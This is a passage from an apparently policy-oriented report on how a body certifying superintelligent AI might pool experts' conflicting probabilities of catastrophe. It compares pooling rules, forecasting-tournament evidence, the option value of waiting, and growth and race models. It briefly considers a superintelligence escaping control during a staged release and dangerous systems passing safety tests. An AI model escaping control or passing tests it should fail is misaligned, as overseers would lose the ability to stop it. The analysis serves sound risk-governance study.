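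Even good questions may resolve very little of the disagreement. In the exercise that Rosenberg and colleagues ran, one of the best questions due to be answered by 2030 was expected to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap between the two groups. Both groups could therefore see the answer, update honestly and still disagree about almost everything that matters for a certificate.

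### How the two camps have forecast so far

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives some direct evidence, because its participants also forecast near-term events. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, covering AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants' accuracy on these questions with their forecasts of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

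The tournament gives no good reason to discount either the high estimates or the low ones, though it can't show that both camps are equally reliable. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change did well on these questions, and individual participants did not beat it. Such questions are a weak test of whether people who expect radical change forecast better or worse than people who don't.

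On the questions about AI, both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. They also gave the lower median probability of extinction from AI.

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
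| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Raiffa's result about updating a linear pool suggests how much weight this should shift. Suppose each group counts as one forecaster and starts with a weight of 50%. If the four outcomes are a single piece of news, that AI improved faster than expected, the average probabilities raise the experts' weight to 72%. If the outcomes are independent, it rises to more than 98%. The 72% figure is closer to the truth, because the same advances in AI lay behind all four outcomes. With that weight, a pool of the two groups' median forecasts of extinction would be only 2.3%, compared with 1.7% when the groups are weighted equally.

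The experts' advantage may also come from a general tendency to expect fast technological change. In the same tournament, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were also less accurate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

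Later forecasts of AI have had similar problems. In a survey of AI experts in late 2025, the median forecast was that the best system would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier systems had already solved 3 between them.

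*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. He says he underestimated it too.

If a certifying body used such results to weight experts, it might give the most influence to people who run the companies applying for certificates. An expert can also be right about how fast AI will improve but wrong about whether it is safe. By the time the body has a superintelligent system to assess, the argument about speed will be largely over, and the experts will be disagreeing about whether the safeguards hold. Forecasts of test scores and hydrogen prices give the body little reason to trust either side more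 on that question.

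## Which rule has forecast better, and does that carry over to catastrophe?

Nobody can test pooling rules on disasters caused by superintelligence, so the evidence comes from forecasts of other events. In those tests, the geometric pool has usually been more accurate than the linear pool, and extremizing has often improved both. However, the questions were mostly about ordinary events such as elections, on which the rules seldom differ as much as they do on the worked panel.

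### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is the square of the gap between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen (0.2²) and 0.64 if it does (0.8²). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the penalty introduced earlier, −ln(q), where q is the probability given to the actual outcome. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance scores 0.22 if it doesn't happen and 1.61 if it does.

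Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Both also reward what *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) calls sharpness subject to calibration, which means giving probabilities as close to 0% or 100% as possible while staying calibrated. The two scores differ most on rare events. If an event happens after one forecaster said 1% and another said 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9.

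### Tests on geopolitical questions

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested pooling rules on forecasts by more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events. Its proposed rule, an extremized geometric pool, beat several widely used ones. Even without extremizing, the geometric pool had a better Brier score than the linear pool or the median.

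The best extremizing factor could be anywhere from about 1.16 to 3.92, given the data. Applied to the worked panel, whose geometric pool is 2.05%, these factors give probabilities of catastrophe from 1.1% down to about 1 in 4 million, a range too wide to be much use for a certificate.

Four of the same researchers also worked on *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). This study used the first year of a tournament in which 1,973 people answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For each question, the researchers split the forecasters into a more expert and a less expert half by self-rated expertise.

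| Forecasters | Rule | Brier score | Brier score after extremizing | Best factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Linear pool | 0.187 | 0.148 | 2.43 |
| More expert | Median | 0.176 | 0.160 | 1.78 |
| Less expert | Linear pool | 0.196 | 0.139 | 3.08 |
| Less expert | Median | 0.184 | 0.153 | 2.34 |

The median did better than the linear pool before extremizing and worse afterwards. The less expert half of the forecasters needed a larger extremizing factor, which fits the theory that people hedge more when they know they are missing information.

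These gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose each factor after they knew the outcomes. They also left out a question that seemed misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. That may be reasonable in a demonstration, but extremizing does the most harm on questions like this, and experts wrongly agreeing that a system is safe would be another case. If the certifying body applied the experts' factor of 2.43 to the worked panel's linear pool, the estimated risk would fall from 13.32% to 1.04%, and the body would issue the certificate.

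In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging helps in tournaments like these almost entirely by cancelling random errors, while more complex methods also extract information spread across the forecasters. How much a panel gains from a complex method therefore depends on how much its members know that their colleagues don't.

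### Tests on Metaculus

Metaculus is a public forecasting website. The table compares several rules for combining its users' forecasts on 899 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes are now known, with more weight on recent forecasts.

| Rule | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Always say 36% | 0.230 | 0.652 |
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
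| Linear pool, extremized by 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric pool, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Geometric pool, extremized away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The geometric pool beats the linear pool slightly on both scores. Judging by the logarithmic scores, the linear pool typically gave a probability of 67.6% to what happened, and the geometric pool gave 69.1%. Weighting mattered more than the choice between the two rules. When every forecast counted equally regardless of age, the Brier scores worsened to 0.138 for the linear pool and 0.130 for the geometric pool.

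The best rule in the table moves probabilities away from 36%, the share of these questions that resolved yes, instead of from 50%. There is no such share for superintelligent systems. On the worked panel, the choice of starting point determined whether extremizing lowered or raised the estimated risk.

In an earlier comparison on 847 questions, the geometric mean of the probabilities did best among the simple rules. It scored 0.114 and 0.368, slightly better than the geometric pool's 0.116 and 0.370. This rule can give a different risk depending on whether the body asks about catastrophe or safety. It probably won because Metaculus users tended to overestimate how likely events were, and it gives lower probabilities than the geometric pool. It did much worse after an analyst reversed every question, and it lost its lead in a later rerun of the comparison. A certifying body would need evidence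 that its experts overestimate catastrophe before it used this rule.

The evidence for extremizing on Metaculus is also mixed. In the earlier comparison, a factor of 2.5 slightly improved the geometric pool's Brier score, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened its logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386. The logarithmic score worsened because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. A smaller factor of about 1.5 improved both scores. Critics reply that some factor will always improve past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated, and that Metaculus users became much less underconfident after 2020. When one critic repeatedly fitted the factor to the latest 100 questions and used it on later ones, the extremized and plain pools performed almost identically over about 200 questions.

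### Simulations with a known right answer

We can observe whether a real event happened, but not how probable it was. Tammet and colleagues avoid this problem by simulating settings where they can calculate the correct probability. In each setting, two sources report numbers about a yes-or-no question, and they measure how much a rule loses by departing from the correct probability.

The loss is measured in bits, using a betting game. A player with £100 who puts the chance of an event at 80% bets £80 on it and £20 against it, at even odds, and ends up with £160 if it happens and £40 if it doesn't. One bit is a doubling of wealth, so after 10 rounds a rule that loses 0.089 bits per round leaves its user with about 54% of the wealth of someone who knew the correct probabilities. After 100 rounds, the user has about 1/478 of that person's wealth.

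The table gives the average loss per round in five settings. The last column is for p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, the chance that at least one of two independent events happens.

| Setting | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two equally likely accounts is true | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.310 |
| Each source has independent evidence, and both started at 50% | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.276 |
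| Both sources report twice the log-odds their evidence justifies | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.381 |
| Two independent attempts, of which one must succeed | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Two attempts, where the better one succeeds whenever the other does | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.118 | 0.087 |

If an analyst doesn't know which of the first three settings applies, the geometric pool is the safest choice, since its largest loss across them is 0.070 bits. It is also exact when both sources repeat the same evidence. Multiplicative pooling is exact in the second setting only because both sources started at 50%. When they started at 30% and the analyst didn't correct for that, multiplicative pooling lost 0.056 bits.

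In the last two settings, the sources give probabilities for different events. The correct answer in the final row is the higher of the two numbers. A certifying body could face the same problem if one expert estimated the risk of an engineered pandemic and another the risk of a military takeover. If the worked panel's five numbers were the probabilities of five independent routes to catastrophe, the total risk would be 62.6%, higher than any single expert's estimate.

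Other settings concern arguments for and against a claim. Suppose the supporting evidence has a strength of 0.8 and the opposing evidence a strength of 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no evidence. If each objection defeats one particular piece of support, the remaining support is 0.71. If the objections arise independently and any one of them would defeat the whole claim, it is 0.56. Using either formula in the other's setting worsens the forecast by about 0.09 or 0.10 bits. A third formula applies when the two sides can't both have decisive evidence. It gives the claim a probability of 0.83 if the remaining uncertainty is divided equally between the two sides.

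The simulations also cover arguments that share some premises, which is a likely weakness in a developer's case for safety. Suppose a developer offers two arguments that the system is safe, each with a 90% chance of holding. Both fail 1% of the time if they are independent, but 5.3% of the time if they share a premise that is only 95% certain. With a threshold of 2%, a body that treated the failure of both arguments as a catastrophe would approve the system in the first case and refuse it in the second.

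### When one mistake costs more than the other

Tammet and colleagues also tested the rules on decisions. A system receives two reports about whether an answer is faulty, then either sends the answer to a human reviewer or releases it. If the penalty for a review is 20% of the penalty for releasing a faulty answer, the system should request a review when the probability of a fault is above 20%. This percentage plays the same role as the certifying body's decision threshold.

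At a threshold of 50%, the linear, geometric and multiplicative pools of two reports always lead to the same decision, so a test that counts correct decisions can't distinguish them. They differ at 20%. When the sources have independent evidence, multiplicative pooling has the lowest possible avoidable loss, 0.165 per round, compared with 0.182 for the linear and geometric pools in the example given. When one of two accounts is true, the linear pool has the lowest loss and multiplicative pooling does worse at both 20% and 80%.

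The reported tests used thresholds from 20% to 80%. A 20% threshold suits a body that considers a catastrophe four times as bad as a success is good, while the 2% threshold in the worked example suits one that considers it 49 times as bad. The simulated sources weren't designed for thresholds that low. In the setting with independent evidence, no source reports a probability below 5%, so at a 2% threshold every answer would go to review under both the linear and geometric pools.

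The choice of score similarly affects the forecasting comparisons. A Brier score combines the losses from mistaken decisions at every possible threshold, weighting each threshold equally. Baron and colleagues justify using it by assuming that they know nothing about the decision and that every threshold from 0% to 100% is equally likely. A certifying body does know something about its threshold, and the logarithmic score suits that body better because it gives thresholds between 1% and 3% about 14 times as much weight as those between 49% and 51%. Even so, the rule with the best overall score could still perform worse than another rule at a 2% threshold.

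The losses can also be much larger for rare events than in the simulations. In the table, using the geometric pool when the linear pool is exact loses only 0.002 bits per round. If the linear pool's 13.32% were the correct probability for the worked panel, using the geometric pool's 2.05% would lose 0.21 bits, about 100 times as much.

### Why ordinary events are a weak test

When forecasts lie mostly between 10% and 90%, the linear and geometric pools typically differ by less than 3 percentage points. For the panel in the worked example, they differ by more than 11 points. In a 1978 experiment, 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, and there was little difference between the rules, but the answers lay between 5% and 95%.

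Real forecasting panels are also much larger. A typical Metaculus question in the comparison had 78 forecasters. If 77 of them averaged 1.65%, as the worked panel's four optimists do, a 78th forecaster at 60% would raise the linear pool to only 2.4%. A good record with panels of that size is weak evidence of how the rule handles an outlier among five people.

Average scores can also hide serious mistakes about rare events. Suppose a type of disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and a rule always gives it 0.1%. The rule understates the danger tenfold, but its average Brier score is only 0.00008 worse than that of a rule that always gives 1%. The gap between the linear and geometric pools on Metaculus was about 70 times as large. The difference in logarithmic score would be larger, at 0.014, but estimating it reliably would take enough questions for several of these disasters to happen.

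None of these comparisons gives separate results for rare or extreme events, and a direct test would be very slow. Four published estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war were 1.40%, 2.21%, 0.39% and 0.40%. Their linear pool is 1.10% and their geometric pool is 0.84%. If one of these pooled figures is correct, it would take more than 800 years without a nuclear war for the evidence to favour the lower one by 10 to 1.

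### Random errors near zero

One argument from the tournaments doesn't depend on the events being ordinary. Baron and colleagues point out that random errors near either end of the probability scale push the linear pool towards 50%. Suppose the right answer is 1%, and one expert's odds are ten times too high while another's are ten times too low, so they report 9.2% and 0.1%. The linear pool is 4.6%, but the geometric pool is 1%.

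This is a good reason to prefer the geometric pool if experts are equally likely to estimate too high or too low, and their errors are of similar size in log-odds. Baron and colleagues consider the first assumption plausible but say it needs testing. That assumption would fail if most of the panel overlooked the same way safeguards could break.

They also simulated forecasts with random errors and hedging, and found that extremizing the average recovered the correct probability to within half a percentage point. That error is small enough for forecasting an election, but it is a quarter of the risk that a certifying body with a 2% threshold would accept.

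### Extremizing when experts share evidence

The case for extremizing depends more on who the forecasters are, because it assumes that each one hedges because they lack evidence that others on the panel have. Experts on AI safety read many of the same papers and discuss them together. If five of them hedge because of the same unanswered question, pooling their estimates doesn't answer it.

In Tammet and colleagues' simulations with two sources, the best extremizing factor depends on how much evidence the sources share. If they have separate evidence and started at 50%, the best factor is 2. If they have the same evidence, it is 1, which means no extremizing. If each has one shared observation and one of its own, the best factor is 1.2, but the result still loses 0.044 bits per round. No single factor can eliminate this loss, because the right adjustment depends on what each source has seen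 in that round.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) notes that people who study the same articles may use different parts of them and so reach different forecasts. The best factor for a panel of AI experts could therefore be somewhat above 1, even if they have all read the same work. But the worked panel's geometric pool is so close to the threshold that a factor of 1.01 would get the system certified, and no tournament result is precise enough to justify choosing 1.01 over 1.

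The body could try to measure the hedging instead of borrowing a factor from election forecasts. Baron and colleagues suggest asking forecasters whether they think an event will happen, how likely they are to be right, and how likely they would be to be right with all the available information. An expert who is 99% sure that a system is safe might answer 99.9% to the last question, which would suggest that much of the stated risk came from missing information. Baron and colleagues expect the answers to be less reliable than ordinary forecasts, since the experts would have to judge the importance of evidence they haven't seen.

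## Which number should feed a decision that cannot be undone?

Forecasters score well when their probabilities are close to what happens, averaged over many questions. A certifying body makes one decision, and its losses from a mistake depend on the stakes as well as on how far off its probability was. Forecasters disagree about whether it should therefore combine its experts' probabilities differently from someone who only wants a good score.

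### A sure 10 or a chance of 500

In one example from this dispute, you choose between 10 for certain and an unknown chance of winning 500. One expert puts the chance at 10% and another at 0.1%. The linear pool is 5.05%, so the gamble is worth 25.25 on average and you should take it. The geometric pool is 1.04%, so it is worth only 5.2 and you should take the 10.

If the second expert instead says 0.0000001%, the linear pool barely changes, but the geometric pool falls to about 0.001%. Under the geometric pool, you should then turn down the gamble even if the prize rises to 500,000. Critics find this absurd, because one of two trusted experts still gives you a 10% chance of winning it.

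The arithmetic is the same if the 500 is a loss and you can pay 10 to prevent it. With estimates of 10% and 0.1%, paying is worthwhile under the linear pool but not under the geometric pool. A certifying body faces this version of the choice, since refusing a certificate means accepting a certain loss to avoid a possible disaster.

The critics would rather work out the consequences under each expert's probability and then average them. For a choice between a fixed gain and a fixed loss, this gives the same answer as the linear pool, because expected loss is proportional to probability. For other quantities, the answers may differ. Suppose two experts put the yearly chance that an institution closes at 10% and 0.1%. Its expected lifetime is about 20 years under the linear pool and about 96 years under the geometric pool. The critics' method averages the experts' own expected lifetimes, 10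 years and 1,000 years, and gives 505 years.

A body that pooled yearly risks of catastrophe would make a similar mistake. If one expert puts the constant yearly risk at 10% and another at 0.1%, their estimates imply risks of 99.5% and 4.9% over 50 years, which average 52%. Averaging the yearly risks first gives 5.05%, which implies a 92.5% risk over 50 years. The body should therefore ask experts about the whole period that the certificate covers and pool those answers.

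### Should the estimate depend on its use?

Supporters of the geometric pool already make an exception for experts with incompatible assumptions, and they suspect that people find the example persuasive because they imagine such experts. If both experts have weighed all the arguments and are well calibrated, the one who says 0.0000001% must have overwhelming evidence. The critics reply that scientists often calculate a probability of one in a trillion from a model and report it without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong.

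The supporters also argue that a probability should summarise the evidence, however it will be used. If the body has a good reason to treat a 2% risk as 5%, it has a good reason to believe the risk is 5%. Otherwise it is adding to the estimate a safety margin that belongs in the decision threshold.

This second argument seems right. Raising the prize from 500 to 500,000 changes what you should do, but it doesn't make winning more likely. The argument doesn't settle which pool gives the right probability, though. The worked panel's geometric pool of 2.05% might be the body's final probability, or only its central guess at what a fuller inquiry would conclude. Suppose it is a guess, and the right odds are equally likely to be five times higher or lower. The probability is then either 9.5% or 0.4%, and the average is 4.9%. The body should then act on 4.9%, even though it thinks the geometric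 pool is centred in the right place.

Supporters agree that disagreement among the experts matters in one way, because it can indicate how far new information might move the estimate. This is important if the body can wait for more information before deciding.

### A model of waiting

Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from delaying an irreversible choice until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed it in 1974, and Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich later used it to interpret the precautionary principle. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies adopting AI, gives the usual conclusion for business that a firm considering an irreversible investment with uncertain returns should generally demand more than a positive expected profit before committing.

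A two-period model shows how much more a certifying body should demand. The body can let the developer build the system now, or wait for one period. Success is worth B and a catastrophe costs L. Waiting costs c, and there is a probability q that it reveals whether the system would cause a catastrophe. If the body's probability of catastrophe is p, building now is worth, on average,

(1 − p)B − pL.

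If the body waits and learns the truth, it approves the system only if it is safe, so it can gain B but can't lose L. If it learns nothing, it faces the original choice again. It then approves the system as long as building has a positive expected value. Waiting is therefore worth

q(1 − p)B + (1 − q)[(1 − p)B − pL] − c,

which simplifies to (1 − p)B − (1 − q)pL − c. This exceeds the value of building now by qpL − c. The term qpL is the expected loss that the body avoids by discovering a danger in time, so waiting is better when

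p > c/(qL).

The value of success drops out because the body can still collect it later. The cost of receiving it late is part of c.

Suppose B is 200, L is 1,000, c is 10 and q is 0.4. The threshold is then 10/400, or 2.5%. Catastrophe is only five times as bad as success is good here, compared with 49 times in the earlier example. If the body had to choose between building now and never building, it should accept any risk below 200/1,200, or 16.7%. Being able to wait lowers that limit to 2.5%.

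The threshold is the same if the body can wait repeatedly. With a 40% chance of an answer each period, it waits 2.5 periods on average, for an average loss of 25. Waiting is worthwhile if p is above 2.5%, because the expected loss it avoids, 1,000p, is then more than 25.

If the risk is above 16.7%, the body should not build unless it learns that the system is safe. Waiting is then worth q(1 − p)B − c, which is positive for any risk below 87.5%. Above 87.5%, the body is so unlikely to learn that the system is safe that it should refuse without waiting.

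| Rule | Probability of catastrophe | Value of building now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 188.0 | 182.0 | Build |
| Geometric pool | 2.05% | 175.4 | 173.6 | Build |
| Trimmed mean | 2.17% | 174.0 | 172.6 | Build |
| Linear pool | 13.32% | 40.2 | 83.4 | Wait |
| Highest estimate | 60% | −520.0 | 22.0 | Wait |

The body loses 1.8 if it waits when 2.05% is the right probability, but 43 if it builds when 13.32% is right. The loss from waiting by mistake can never exceed c, which is 10 here, while the loss from building by mistake keeps growing with the risk. So a body that is unsure whether 2.05% is right has a reason to wait that it wouldn't have if it were sure.

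### When the pooling rule changes the decision

The choice of pooling rule affects the decision only when the threshold lies between the pooled probabilities. The next table keeps B at 200 and c at 10, and varies the chance of learning the truth and the cost of a catastrophe.

| Chance of learning the truth | Cost of catastrophe | Build if the risk is below | Median (1%) | Geometric (2.05%) | Linear (13.32%) | Highest (60%) |
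|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10,000 | 0.25% | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1.25% | Build | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 40% | 1,000 | 2.5% | Build | Build | Wait | Wait |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10% | Build | Build | Wait | Refuse |
| 5% | 1,000 | 16.7% | Build | Build | Build | Refuse |

In the first row, a catastrophe is 50 times as bad as success is good, and the body should wait even if it uses the median. In the last row, the body would learn so little by waiting that waiting is never worthwhile, so it should build or refuse at once.

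A legal ceiling on risk would replace this calculation. If the ceiling were one in a million, the body would refuse the certificate under all these rules, because even the most optimistic expert's estimate, 0.1%, is a thousand times higher. The choice of pooling rule therefore matters most to people who think a risk between 1% and 15% might be worth taking.

### How much would waiting reveal?

The result depends heavily on q, which nobody has measured. The exercise with worried and sceptical forecasters is discouraging, since even one of its best near-term questions was expected to close only 1 point of a 20-point gap. If the body learned equally little by waiting on a real certificate, q would be closer to 5% than to 40%, and building would be the better choice under the linear pool.

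A certifying body could learn more than those forecasters because it would have an actual system to examine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects safety research to advance very rapidly for perhaps weeks or months once researchers can study the real system instead of its weaker predecessors. He expects progress to slow as they run out of easy problems. He concludes that the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full release.

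One version of his model includes safety tests. The system's initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, averaging 50%. A system with risk r fails each test with probability r. If we ignore any safety work done in the meantime, one pass would lower the average risk to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. These tests easily separate terrible systems from passable ones, but a system with a 10% risk passes nearly as often as one with a 20% risk.

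Bostrom argues that, with tests like these, the decision-maker should respond to the results instead of fixing a launch date, launching early if the system keeps passing and delaying if it keeps failing. He adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a similar condition from business research, that delay creates an option only if there is a real decision to make later. If political pressure would force the body to approve the system after a year whatever it found, waiting the year would have no option value.

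The two-period model also assumes that any answer the test gives is correct. If a dangerous system has a probability f of passing, waiting prevents only a fraction 1 − f of the losses it would prevent with a perfect test, and the threshold becomes c/(q(1 − f)L). If half of dangerous systems pass, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 5%. The fifth expert in the worked example might think that all of them would pass. On that view, waiting for the test would achieve nothing, and at a 60% risk the body should refuse immediately.

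Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, which means expanding a technology and observing the effects. Learning by doing risks making a dangerous technology widespread before anyone knows it is dangerous. Waiting delays the benefits, and some side effects may appear only after a technology has been widely used for long enough.

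Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may expand the technology in each period and changes as the regulator learns more. Companies may want to expand faster than society would like because they keep much of the gain or don't bear all of the harm, and they may know things the regulator doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, a suitable speed limit gives the regulator the best guaranteed result across all the ways a company might learn and all the preferences for faster expansion it might have. A company that goes slower than the limit does so to keep its options open, and this never leaves the regulator worse off.

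The certifying body could approve superintelligence in stages. But this works only if the body can still stop the next expansion after a bad result. If a superintelligence escaped control during its first limited release, the body would have no later chance to stop it. The body would therefore need to be confident that a failure at each stage would be survivable, which is part of what the experts disagree about.

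*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two states racing to build advanced AI, assumes that time spent on safety research makes a safe system more likely. The assumption is plausible, but it can't help the certifying body estimate how much safer a year's delay would make a particular system. The paper also doesn't estimate the value of the option to wait, leaving that for future research.

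### Growth that a delay gives up

Delay can be costly because superintelligence might bring enormous benefits. The economist Charles Jones offers the best-known attempt to weigh them against extinction. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the simplest model supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but also carries a constant yearly risk of ending humanity. Society should keep using it as long as

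yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of a person's yearly consumption. Jones puts this at about 6 for the United States today. At a yearly risk of 2%, the cost is 12% of consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain, so society should stop at once. At 1%, the cost is only 6%, so it should start. It should stop later, because people value their lives more as they become richer.

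How long society should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When it is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit. With a yearly risk of 1% and γ equal to 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ equal to 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, when the total risk has reached 4%. Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% for illustration.

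His second model is closer to the certifying body's decision, because all the risk comes at once when society adopts the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If AI brings only growth and γ is 2, the worked panel's geometric pool of 2.05% is below the limit and its linear pool of 13.32% is above it. If γ is 3, both are above the limit. But if AI also halves the death rate, both are below the limit for either value of γ. Medical benefits matter this much because extra years of life can compensate for a risk of death more directly than extra wealth can. For this panel, the body's view of what superintelligence would do for medicine could matter more than its choice of pooling rule.

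Giving more weight to the distant future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model. With infinite consumption and γ equal to 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same. If the death rate halves, it raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future generations' longer lives also count for more. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would support lower limits.

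Society can only adopt or reject the AI in this model, so neither a low limit nor a high one is an argument against waiting. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until further research can no longer reduce the risk, and only then apply his limits. Houlden extended the analysis in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 reported that the original code had missed the best answer in some cases, and that the new code found some cases where a pause was worthwhile.

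### Lives that a delay gives up

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could prevent most such deaths by curing disease and ageing. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and would have 1,400 if their death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. An immediate launch with a risk x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

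(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% is not a recommendation. The calculation values a tiny chance of an extremely long life as highly as a much better chance of an ordinary one, and few people would accept that gamble. It also compares launching now only with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay, he finds that very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the system is soon safe enough. Very slow progress also favours an early launch, unless the initial risk is extremely high, because waiting would achieve little.

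His assumptions can be applied to a one-year delay on the worked panel. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of people die each year. If only the chance of living to see a successful launch matters, a year's wait is worthwhile when safety work cuts the risk enough to offset those deaths. The linear pool's 13.32% risk would have to fall below 11.1%. With the geometric pool's 2.05%, more people would die during the delay than the launch was expected to kill, so a one-year wait would not be worthwhile even if it eliminated the risk.

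That conclusion depends on counting only people who are already alive. If the aim is instead to preserve humanity's future, deaths from old age don't count against waiting, but other threats to human survival do. If those threats amounted to 0.1% a year, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced AI risk from 2.05% to below about 1.95%. In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he had planned to analyse this aim too, but left it out to keep the paper from growing longer.

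The omission matters for a certificate because the catastrophe the body wants to prevent includes the loss of every future generation. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. An earlier analysis, *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk. A body whose members or advisers are old or ill might therefore be more willing to approve a system than the public it serves, even if both agree on how large the risk is.

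### Rivals who build anyway

The two-period model assumes that nothing happens while the body waits, but a rival might build its own superintelligence and cause the catastrophe the body was trying to avoid. Suppose that waiting adds a 1% chance of this, and that building first would remove it. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold for waiting rises from 2.5% to about 5.4%. If the added chance is 4%, the threshold rises to about 13.4%, and building is narrowly better even with the linear pool's probability. A 4% chance would be reasonable if a rival had a 30% chance of launching a system as dangerous as the linear pool suggests.

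A delay might therefore be safe only for as long as the leading developer stays ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models pauses in AI development. In its model, a leader that stops alone can pause for about 12 months before its follower overtakes it. This figure is almost the same whether AI would otherwise take 18 or 36 months to reach its final level, but it is mostly an assumption, because the model was fitted to a catch-up time of 12 months.

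In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) also uses a limit of about a year, which he takes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He asks how much safety a developer could gain in that time. In his main scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows it down. Safety research can halve the danger roughly every three months if the developer devotes all its computing power to it. To keep the monthly risk below a ceiling of about 1%, the developer needs nearly six halvings, or about 17 months of such research. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the rival allows.

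Spending 17 of those months on safety alone would leave only 13 for development, which takes 18 at the original pace. But the developer can do part of the safety research during development, because Gan assumes that its computing power doubles every six months. If it starts a year late, it can match the original pace using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can spend more of the rest on safety. In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

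If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, no policy can keep both the ceiling and the deadline. Gan points out that nobody knows the true figure, and that the regulator has to write its rules before finding out. The 75% and the other main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the 8% is no more reliable than those judgements.

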